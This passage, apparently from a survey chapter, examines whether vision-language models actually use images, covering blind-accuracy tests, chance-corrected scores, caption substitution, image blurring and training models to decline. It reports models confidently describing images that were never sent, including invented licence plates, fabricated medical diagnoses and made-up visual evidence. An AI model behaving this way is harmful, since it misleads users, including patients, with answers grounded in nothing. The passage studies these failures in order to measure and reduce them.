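| Model and questions | All | Hard set | Error on easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC, open | 41.66% | 18.12% | 26.70% |
| MAC, binary | 71.70% | 58.77% | 21.36% |
| MAC, total | 55.37% | 30.54% | 23.70% |
| LXMERT, open | 47.02% | 25.27% | 22.92% |
| LXMERT, binary | 77.63% | 63.02% | 13.93% |
| LXMERT, total | 61.07% | 38.43% | 17.87% |

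LXMERT did better than MAC on both sets. Amizadeh and colleagues attribute its lead on the hard set to pretraining on large amounts of image and text data, which supplies knowledge when the features are unclear. Both models failed many questions that fixed rules could answer, and MAC got almost a quarter of the easy set wrong.

### Calibration lets the question adjust what the system perceives

Amizadeh and colleagues then tried to improve the logic's results on hard questions. They added a network that reads the words in the program and adjusts the probabilities after each step:

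C(α) = c·αᵃ / (c·αᵃ + d·(1 − c)·(1 − α)ᵇ)

Here α is the original probability, and a, b, c and d come from the added network. The value c is a prior, the probability assigned to the statement before the system uses the image. When c is 0.5 and the other values are 1, the formula leaves α unchanged.

Suppose the perception network gives a lamp a probability of only 0.4, because the lamp is the same colour as the wall. If the question mentions books and the network has learned that lamps often stand near books, it might set c to 0.8. With the other values still at 1, the adjusted probability is

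0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The answer changes from "no" to "yes". But if the original probability were 0.02, the same adjustment would raise it only to 0.08. The prior can therefore change the answer in a doubtful case, but not easily when the visual evidence is clear.

Calibration raised overall accuracy from 51.45% to 54.76%. All of the gain came from binary questions, where accuracy rose from 64.65% to 71.99%. Accuracy on open questions stayed at 41.22%.

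| Binary questions | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the hard set | 4.42% | 37.82% |
| Error on the easy set | 2.21% | 9.20% |

(The first column is not exactly zero because the system now used its own question parser, and some of its programs differed from those that defined the two sets.)

For every 100 binary questions, calibration corrected about 12 answers and made about 5 correct answers wrong. Overall consistency also fell, from 87.22% to 84.48%. Amizadeh and colleagues warn that models risk such mistakes when they depart from strict logic to gain accuracy.

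### A language prior also earns points on the hard set

By this measure, the calibrated system reasons much better than the original. Yet the part that improved its score only reads words from the question and learns which answers are likely. Amizadeh and colleagues list language priors as one way models recover the right answer when perception fails. The hard-set score therefore measures reasoning together with all the other ways a model can make up for weak visual information.

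MAC scored 58.77% on the hard set's binary questions, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. In Hudson and Manning's experiments, a question-only network scored 61.90% on GQA's ordinary binary questions and 22.69% on open ones, compared with MAC's 18.12% on the hard open questions. About 30% of the hard set is binary. If a network had the question-only network's two scores on a mixture with that proportion, it would get about 34% right overall, more than MAC and less than LXMERT.

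This comparison is rough because the hard questions may also be harder to guess than the average GQA question, since the logic's perception network was trained on GQA's answers and could have learned some of the common ones. Testing a question-only network on the hard set would settle this, but Amizadeh and colleagues report no such score.

A model could also succeed by extracting more from the features. The logic relies on one fairly small network to recognise every object and attribute. If that network fails to recognise a blurred cup and MAC succeeds, MAC gets credit for reasoning even though it succeeded through better perception.

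The easy set has a similar weakness, because blind guesses on binary questions are right half the time. Amizadeh and colleagues conclude that the features were sufficient for about two thirds of the binary questions, since the logic answered 65.08% of them correctly. But the score would also be 65% if the features were sufficient for only 30% of the questions and the answers to the other 70% were random guesses.

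Lucky guesses affect the open questions less, and on those questions LXMERT led MAC by about seven points on the hard set. This is reasonable evidence that LXMERT makes better use of incomplete visual information, but not that it does so by reasoning.

### Training with perfect sight

Another approach is to train a network on correct visual input and see what it learns. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) trained a small version of LXMERT on GQA, using the correct objects and their positions instead of a detector's output. They gave it all the annotated objects in each image, not just those relevant to the question.

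This "perfect-sight" model scored 91.5% on GQA's validation questions, while a network of the same design with detector features scored 61.7%. The gap was wider on GQA-OOD's rarest answers, where the perfect-sight model scored around 80% and the ordinary one 22%, according to figures in *Visual Question Answering: A Survey on Techniques and Common Trends in Recent Literature* (2023).

Kervadec and colleagues conclude, much as they did in their work on GQA-OOD, that unreliable vision is the main obstacle to learning to reason.

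They also looked for signs of reasoning inside the model. In one experiment, they replaced some of its attention weights with a plain average over all items:

| Attention replaced by an average | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Between image regions | 91.4% |
| From image regions to words | 52.8% |
| Between words | 37.9% |

The model apparently adds visual information to the words and then mostly relates the words to each other. When Kervadec and colleagues disabled attention units at random, the model also began to fail on different kinds of question at different points, which suggests that some units had specialised. The ordinary model showed no such pattern.

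Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that the perfect-sight model reasons. A high score on rare answers means that the model does not simply repeat the usual ones. But when the input already labels an object correctly, finding a rare answer may take only one step. *VisQA* (2021), which presents a tool for inspecting the same kind of model, similarly notes that correctly linking a word to an object does not guarantee correct reasoning.

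The experiment is better at measuring how much poor perception lowers the score. Kervadec and colleagues also took a model trained on correct labels and tested it on the detector's predicted labels, without retraining it. It scored 58.8%, about 33 points below the perfect-sight result. Some of that drop may come from unfamiliar input as well as missing information, because the model had not been trained on labels with mistakes.

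They then used the perfect-sight model as a starting point for training an ordinary one on detector features:

| Test | Ordinary start | Perfect-sight start |
|---|---|---|
| GQA, all questions | 52.4% | 56.8% |
| GQA-OOD, frequent answers | 49.5% | 55.5% |
| GQA-OOD, rare answers | 42.9% | 48.5% |

The new starting point improved the model on both rare and frequent answers, but slightly more on frequent ones, so the gap between the two grew from 6.6 to 7.0 points. Kervadec and colleagues take the gain on rare answers as a sign that the model had acquired reasoning and not just more biases, but the model did not become less dependent on common answers.

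A follow-up paper, *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2021), reports that this transfer loses much of what the perfect-sight model learned. It proposes also training the model to predict the sequence of reasoning operations each question requires.

### Giving a fixed language model different descriptions

Vision-language models can answer in text and read long descriptions, so researchers can replace the image with words. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* (2026) introduces the Vision-Stripping Test, in which the same text-only language model, Qwen3-8B, always answers the questions and only the information it receives about the image changes.

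That information can come from software that reads text or tables in the image, or from a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The small model writes either a general caption or, when given the question, a description of the relevant details. In the most elaborate version, it can call a tool and use the result to select its next action, for up to three steps.

| Information about the image | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | OCRBench v2 | ChartQA |
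|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 31.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain text in the image | 44.0 | 32.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Text, tables, layout and measurements | 50.2 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| General caption | 55.4 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 21.0 |
| Description guided by the question | 51.1 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Up to three steps of tool use | 63.0 | 47.0 | 52.5 | 33.0 |

MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, used here with ten options per question. OCRBench v2 tests reading text in images, and ChartQA tests answering questions about charts. The scores are out of 100.

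Reading out the text barely helped, but adding its layout raised the OCRBench v2 score from 2 to 35. The language model had not changed, so it must have been able to answer the extra questions once it had the right information, and the gain can be attributed to the description. A gain from question-guided descriptions would be harder to attribute, because a model that is given the question can do some of the reasoning when selecting what to mention, even though it is instructed not to answer.

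Comparing these scores with those of a complete vision-language model is harder, because the systems differ in both perception and reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored only 25.8 on MMMU-Pro when it answered from the image, which is lower than Qwen3-8B scored without any information about the image, probably because Qwen3-8B is the stronger language model. On ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 40 by itself, more than Qwen3-8B did with any of the descriptions, so the descriptions must have lost useful details.

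The paper also goes down the rows of the table and sorts questions by the first kind of information that led to a correct answer, which it argues isolates what each kind contributes. For example, the full tool-using version was the first to solve 16% of the OCRBench v2 questions but none of the MMMU questions.

These shares can include lucky guesses, however. On MMMU-Pro, the model first solved 9% of the questions with plain text, but its total score rose by only one point. It must therefore have given wrong answers to about 8% of all the questions after previously getting them right. Any change to the prompt can turn some wrong guesses into right ones. The tool-using version was the first to solve only 6% of MMMU-Pro, and chance alone might produce a gain of that size. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval for that version's score of 47 runs from about 38 to 57.

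### Replacing the image with a caption inside the same model

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, kept the vision-language model and replaced only its image. They tested eight open models on nine benchmarks. Another model, InternVL3-14B, wrote a caption for each image, and every model received the same captions. They measured the loss as

caption substitution = (accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image

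A value of 0 means the model does as well with the caption as with the image, and a negative value means it does better with the caption. In about a third of the model-benchmark combinations, the model did at least as well with the caption.

The figures for MMMU make it possible to calculate each model's accuracy with captions:

| Model | With image | With caption |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 57.4% | 53.1% |
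| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.6% | 57.9% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 45.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.2% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 58.0% | 55.0% |

The InternVL3.5 models seem much weaker than the others when given images, but slightly better when given captions. Their language models could evidently answer the questions, so their low scores came from how they handled images, which an ordinary leaderboard would not show.

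The opposite result, a large loss with captions, is harder to interpret. In one CLEVR example, the question was about the shape of a small, partly hidden yellow object. The object was a cube, but the caption described it as apparently "cylindrical or rounded", so the model reasoned correctly from a wrong description when it answered "a cylinder". A loss can also mean that the caption left out the relevant detail, which is likely when its author has not seen the question.

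A small loss also doesn't prove that the model gets the answer from the image. The model may be able to answer without either the image or the caption, so the test also requires a blind score. Fu and colleagues included one for this reason.

### Presenting the same problem as text and as a picture

Captions leave things out, but some problems can be stated equivalently in text and images. In *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built CrossMath, a benchmark with text-only, image-only and combined versions of each problem, each containing the information needed to solve it. They find a gap between models' reasoning on text and on images.

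*VisTIRA* (2026) gives figures for mathematics problems presented as text or as images:

| Model | Text | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.94% | 73.94% | 6.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.19% | 58.77% | 5.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 86.46% | 84.26% | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 90.66% | 89.59% | 1.07 |

The Qwen3-VL models answered a random sample of 814 problems, and the other two models answered 5,000. In the sample of 814, a one-point gap is about eight problems. The paper attributes the smaller gaps to better image encoders and training.

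A gap of this kind could still come from misreading a symbol in the image. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) separates this from other causes by extracting the text from the image and giving the model the extracted version:

text − image = (text − extracted text) + (extracted text − image)

Each term stands for the model's accuracy with that input. The first difference on the right is the accuracy lost to reading errors. The second, which the paper calls the reasoning-access gap, is the remaining loss when the model works directly from the image. Every model the paper tested did worse with images than with equivalent text, which the paper presents as evidence of such a gap.

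The remaining gap could have causes other than weaker reasoning ability. The paper suggests that the visual features may match the right words in meaning without activating the same reasoning. Another possible cause, according to Fu and colleagues, is that models tend to give much shorter answers and skip calculations when a problem appears as an image, so a model may be able to solve the problem but fail to write out the necessary steps. The size of the gap also depends on the font and resolution of the text in the image.

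These tests work best for equations, tables and other content with an exact written form. They are hard to extend to a question about a facial expression, because any written description might leave out something the face shows.

*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method that avoids rewriting the images. From the results of many models on many questions, it estimates how much each question depends on combining text and image, and how well each model combines them. On MMMU, the highest-scoring model had a high estimated ability to combine text and image, while the next two did well mainly through their ability with text. These estimates depend on the statistical model being right, and they don't separate perception from reasoning, because combining text and image includes both.

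### Rewarding a description that is enough to answer from

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, turned the caption test into a training method. A vision-language model first receives the image and the question, and writes a description c, its reasoning and an answer. The same model then tries to answer again from only the question q and its own description. It earns a visual reward if this second answer is correct:

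r_visual = 1 if f(c, q) = a*, and 0 otherwise

where f is the model and a* is the right answer. The first answer earns a separate reward. Training calculates the two learning signals separately before combining them, so that a correct answer doesn't hide a poor description.

The researchers compared this with training on the same 47,000 examples using only the reward for the answer. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

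| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The visual reward helped all three models, though for the two Qwen models most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the answers.

It is less clear that the method reduced the use of shortcuts. Li and colleagues define the language shortcut rate as the share of questions that a model answers correctly even though its description of the image is not sufficient to answer them. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, tests whether the description is sufficient by trying to answer from it and the question. For the 7B Qwen model, the paper gives an average rate of 9.8% with the visual reward and 10.1% without it, but the seven individual results average 8.7% in both cases. For the 3B model, they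 average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it.

The rate is also ambiguous. The model still has the image when it gives its first answer, so it may have used a visual detail that it didn't mention, and the answer would be wrongly counted as a language shortcut. The judge may also answer from the question and its own knowledge, in which case a real shortcut would go uncounted.

The visual reward has the same weakness. If the question is "What color is the banana?" and the description only mentions a banana, the model can answer "yellow" and earn the reward whenever the banana is yellow. Even a description of the wrong scene can earn it if the answer is easy to guess. To credit the description for the answer, one would also have to check that the model fails when it receives the question alone.

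## How much can today's models answer without the image?

Current vision-language models often do well when given only the question. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) measured how often models describe an image that isn't there and how much of their benchmark scores they keep without images.

### Models describe images that nobody sent

For the first measurement, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" They sent each question to the models without an image or other instructions. They then used GPT-5 to check whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

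The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. All the leading models had average mirage rates above 60%. Most of the rates rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt included an instruction, common in benchmark tests, to base statements on the visual evidence.

The answers were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

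In a separate test, the prompt mentioned one attachment and asked for a diagnosis, but no image was attached. Across 200 runs for each of five kinds of medical image, Gemini-3-Pro reported disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. Its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. An app that loses an uploaded photograph without detecting the error could therefore return an alarming diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

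Models pointed out missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces the researchers used. But when a chat message mentioned an attachment, mirage rates were similar across the two.

### Chance inflates the mirage score

For the second measurement, Asadi and colleagues defined

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

In tests on six benchmarks, three general and three medical or biological, GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

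The prompts encouraged guessing. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they required the model to select an answer. They also named the dataset, which by itself raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on the two benchmarks where the researchers checked this.

A ratio of two accuracies also counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 75% of a set of yes/no questions correctly with the images and guesses at random without them. It gets 50% right by guessing, so its mirage score is 50/75, or 67%.

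To correct for this, suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability c of being right each time. Its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (a − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the k without images by the k with images gives

corrected score = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, call this chance-corrected blind retention. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro (47.9%) without images and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is 47.9 / 76.0 = 63%. Each question in this version had four options, so c is 25% and the corrected score is (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 45%.

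Asadi and colleagues give similar counts for three of the models on three benchmarks, which they used for B-Clean, a method of filtering out questions that models can answer blind. The last two columns follow from these counts, assuming five options per question on MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy):

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
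| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
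| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro kept about half or more of their accuracy. Gemini-3-Pro, the newer of the two Gemini models, kept much less.

The Gemini-3-Pro counts don't fit one of the paper's main claims, that every model's accuracy without images was larger than its gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its mirage scores here average only 50%, so it would need to average about 90% on the other three benchmarks to reach an overall average of 70%. The counts may come from a separate run.

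The correction can change how two benchmarks compare. Ye and colleagues found that, without images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark. After correction, the figures were 27% and 66%.

### A model can answer blind and still use the image

A mirage score doesn't show what a model does when it has the image. A model that answers "yellow" to a question about a banana it can't see may still answer "green" when it sees a green one. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone can't show whether an answer given with an image came from the text. The paper compares a model's responses with and without the image, and treats the result only as a proxy.

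There is direct evidence that models use images when they have them. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaced a model's stored representation of an image while the model was answering a counting question. The replacement came from a version of the image with some objects recoloured so that the correct count was different. The model's answers shifted accordingly, though less so once it had written down the attributes it needed.

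Ye and colleagues found that a model trained without images can still depend on them when tested. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry questions with the diagrams removed, then tested it with diagrams. Its accuracy rose by 13.7 points from 17.5%, more than half the 23.8-point gain from training with diagrams. When they also removed the diagrams from the test, the gain was only 4.4 points.

### Telling a model to guess lowers its score

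Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 with a prompt in which they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess and a reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of the 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

They suggest that when the model treats its answer as a guess, it relies on obvious clues in the question, but that otherwise it responds as if it had an image and also uses less obvious patterns in the benchmark. This is a hypothesis, since they did not examine the model's internals. Asking the model for a reason could also have affected its answers.

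Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by having a model answer without the image, but this method will miss some of them.

### A text-only model beat radiologists on chest X-rays

Asadi and colleagues then tested how much a model could learn from a benchmark's questions alone. They used ReXVQA (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. GPT-4o wrote the questions and options from radiologists' reports, without access to the X-rays.

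Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 of these questions. On held-out questions, it did better than all the frontier vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The questions are unlikely to have been in its pretraining data, because it was released about nine months before ReXVQA.

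The radiologists in Pal and colleagues' study were three residents, doctors still in specialist training, who answered questions on 200 cases. The best of them scored 77.27%, while MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, scored 83.84% on the same cases. Pal and colleagues presented this result as a milestone for AI. The text-only result shows that a model can beat the residents on this benchmark without being able to read an X-ray.

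The text-only model had 100,000 examples from which to learn how GPT-4o writes questions, an advantage the residents lacked. Similarly, on DAQUAR in 2015, a trained network that saw no images beat people who were guessing. The X-ray result does not show that the frontier models ignored the images. It illustrates Brown and colleagues' warning that an ordinary blind test does not measure what a model could learn from patterns in the questions.

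Asadi and colleagues did not identify the patterns. Nearly three quarters of ReXVQA's questions are about the presence or absence of findings, so GPT-4o may have worded true findings differently from the false ones it invented.

### GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% without images on open questions

The models in the Mirage study date from 2025. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model released in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 522 questions about what an image or video implies. One question is whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. Models answer in their own words, and another model, Claude Opus 5, checks the answers against written criteria.

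GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, which gives a mirage score of 12%. People scored 93.1%. Without images or videos, the model passed only four questions on all three attempts, though it passed 67 at least once. Many of the 67 had two possible answers, such as left or right.

Other questions contained clues to the answer. One asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported the answer. The model correctly inferred a flood, then invented uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence.

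This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra relies less on text than GPT-5.1 did. The questions weren't multiple-choice, and the blind prompt told the model not to guess if it lacked information, whereas Asadi and colleagues' prompts required an answer. With a prompt like theirs, GPT-6 Astra would probably have scored higher. Even with the instruction not to guess, it described things it could not see.

### Answers often survive a damaged image

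Other tests from 2026 damage the image but leave the question unchanged. They used open models from 2023 to 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the newest models.

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, covered parts of the image in black or mixed it with random noise. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest of their seven models (MME tests perception and cognition more broadly):

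| Benchmark | Full image | Three quarters black | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 96% | 81% | 60% | 50% |
| A-OKVQA | 90% | 72% | 73% | 51% |
| MME | 92% | 81% | 81% | 54% |

The model clearly uses the image, since its accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions falls to chance without one. But it still gets most answers right with three quarters of the image covered. Although Lan and colleagues describe all the results without an image as near chance, chance on A-OKVQA would be 25% if it kept its usual four options, and the model could then answer many of those questions from the text alone.

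Lan and colleagues then targeted the object that the question was about. They used POPE questions for which the object was present, so the right answer was originally "yes". The ranges cover the models they tested:

| Change to the image | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| Object's pixels blacked out | 67–94% |
| Black box over the object | 44–84% |
| Object replaced with something else | 27–63% |

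Some of these "yes" answers are reasonable. A black shape with the outline of a dog is good evidence of a dog, and a plate and knife on a table make a hidden fork likely. The models said "yes" less often when a box hid the outline and some of the surroundings. The "yes" answers in the last row are harder to justify, because the picture now shows a different object and the right answer is "no".

Lan and colleagues also offered the models "unknown" as an answer. Without an image, six of the seven never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. Two of those six, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B, chose it for about 80% of very noisy images.

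### An unchanged answer can have an innocent explanation

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred images from twelve benchmarks in seven steps. By the last step, the outlines of objects were no longer recognisable. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step:

| Model | Same answer at the strongest blur | Same answer at every step |
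|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 57.6% | 48.1% |

The stricter count excludes many chance matches. If a model guessed "yes" or "no" independently each time, it would match its original answer at all seven steps only (1/2)⁷ = 0.8% of the time.

Guesses about the same question are usually not independent. A model may answer "no" whenever an object isn't clear in the image. This could explain a result on RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct.

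Suppose a model answers 93% of questions correctly from clear images, and half of its answers are "no". If it answers "no" to everything once the images are blurred, half of its answers stay the same, and about 93% of those are still correct. Overall accuracy drops to about 50%. This is close to what Zhou and colleagues found, even though the model in this example used every clear image.

The examples also include answers that are harder to justify. When asked what some cows were eating, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every level of blur, although the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what was in the image to what cows generally eat.

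Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the region relevant to the question and measured how much the model's probabilities for its next word changed:

VSI = Σₐ P(a | q, v) · log [ P(a | q, v) / P(a | q, v′) ]

Here v is the original image, v′ is the blurred one, and the sum covers every possible next word. Zhang counts a model as insensitive on a question if its visual sensitivity index (VSI) is below 0.05. If a model's only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a drop in the probability of "yes" from 99% to 95% gives a VSI of about 0.025, which counts as insensitive. A drop to 90% gives 0.071, which is above the threshold.

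Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions fell below the threshold. On a sample of 200 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to blurring a region of the image on about 42%, but to blurring the whole image on only 6%. The models do respond to images, but often not to the region that seems most relevant.

Zhang argues that the visual information reaches the model but doesn't affect its answer. On 83 questions where Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, a simple classifier using only the output of each model's image encoder could tell blurred from clear images with 72% to 79% accuracy. But the models' most likely next word changed on only 2% to 11% of these questions.

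This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can detect blur that shouldn't change the answer. If a blurred cup is still recognisable as a cup, the answer should stay the same. The questions were also chosen because blurring barely affected one of the models, and Zhang found that models tend to be insensitive on the same questions.

### The training loss can be almost as low without looking

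Why would training produce models that answer without an image? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this to the training objective. Early VQA networks had little to gain from the image when the question almost settled the answer, and the same applies here. At best, using the image lowers the average loss from H(A | Q), the entropy of the answer given the question, to H(A | Q, V), its entropy given the image as well. The difference is

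H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

which is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose the wording determines the answer to nine out of ten training questions, and the tenth is an evenly balanced yes/no question that can't be answered without the image. The best possible model that ignores the image has an average loss of 0.1 bits, compared with 0 for a perfect model that uses it, so training only weakly favors using the image.

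A model that uses the image still has a lower loss than one that ignores it, by an amount that depends on the data. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, from X-rays to documents, having the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points.

They also argue that ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a confident answer about one. They suggest that a model then answers as if it had the image most likely to accompany the question. This could explain Gemini-3-Pro's bias towards disease, since people often publish medical images to show an abnormality.

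### Training on wrong images teaches models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the component that passes image features to the language model, so that the right image's features match the question better than a wrong image's do. The second trains the language model on each question paired with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain, and a wrong image from another domain. The model should answer when it has the right image and decline in the other three cases.

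They define the mirage rate as the share of blank or wrong images for which the model responds as if the image supported the question. Asadi and colleagues' rate covers only missing images, while *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) calculates the share of all inputs, including valid ones. On the latter's test set, a system that never refuses has a rate of 75%, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

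On held-out questions, TIDE reduced the mirage rate in all 15 training runs, which covered ten open models. The rates were between 45.0% and 88.2% before training and between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four runs were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, wrong image from another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong image from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
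| Refusals, right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The model learned to reject blank images almost perfectly but still accepted many wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. It also refused more valid questions. In the run with the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, InternVL3-8B declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

The mirage rates are probably too high. A language model labeled the answers, and when Ahmed and colleagues checked its mirage labels against human labels, only about 60% matched.

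In further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning with only valid images raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. When the training data also included questions that no image could answer, with refusals as the targets, the rate was 77.3%. Training on all four versions of each question lowered it to 6.1%. Wrong images chosen at random worked as well as carefully matched ones.

These results support the second part of the argument, about missing examples, better than the first. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a loss that includes a certain contrast between right and wrong images would rule out models that ignore the image. But when they trained a model with that contrast, its mirage rate barely changed. The first stage of TIDE uses a different contrast, which the proof does not cover.

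TIDE also reduced the mirage rate on MMStar, a benchmark it had not trained on, from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. Learning to reject wrong images did not noticeably improve the model's use of correct ones on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image. Accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference within sampling error.

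## What do models answer when the image contradicts what they expect?

Researchers can test whether a model follows the image or its language prior by showing it an image for which the usual answer is wrong. If the model is asked the color of a green banana, the answer "yellow" follows the prior and "green" follows the image. With a yellow banana, both would lead to the same answer.

The paired images in VQA v2 used a similar principle, but workers had to find them among existing photographs. Researchers can now generate pictures of almost anything, such as a ring-shaped football. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, set out what such a test needs. If a_prior is the expected answer and a_test is the one in the image, then

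P(a_prior | q) ≥ δ₁ and P(a_test | q) ≤ δ₄

P(a_test | q, v) ≥ δ₂ and P(a_prior | q, v) ≤ δ₄

where δ₁ and δ₂ are high thresholds and δ₄ is a low one. The question alone must strongly suggest one answer, and the image must clearly show another. Luo and colleagues based these judgments on what people would expect, so a particular model may expect something else.

Some wrong answers match neither the prior nor the image, as when a model miscounts a five-legged dog's legs as six. It therefore helps to know how many answers match the prior, as well as how many are correct.

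### A pink tiger that four models called a flamingo

Luo and colleagues' benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions with three images each. One image shows the expected answer and two show unexpected ones. A sentence before each question states the usual fact, to strengthen the prior. For example, one item first states that flamingos often stand on one leg, then asks what pink animal is standing on one leg in the water. Four models answered as follows:

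| Animal in the image | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 Vision 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | Flamingo | Flamingo | Flamingo | Flamingo |
| Tiger | Flamingo | Flamingo | Flamingo | Flamingo |
| Penguin | Penguin | Flamingo | Penguin | Penguin |

This was one of the harder items. Over the whole benchmark, the models gave the unexpected answer more often than not:

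| | Unexpected answers, with the fact | Expected answers, with the fact | Unexpected answers, without the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.33% | 99.67% | 98.67% |
| GPT-4o, no image | 0.0% | 92.33% | 0.17% |
| GPT-4o | 66.17% | 91.00% | 56.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.00% | 84.33% | 59.33% |
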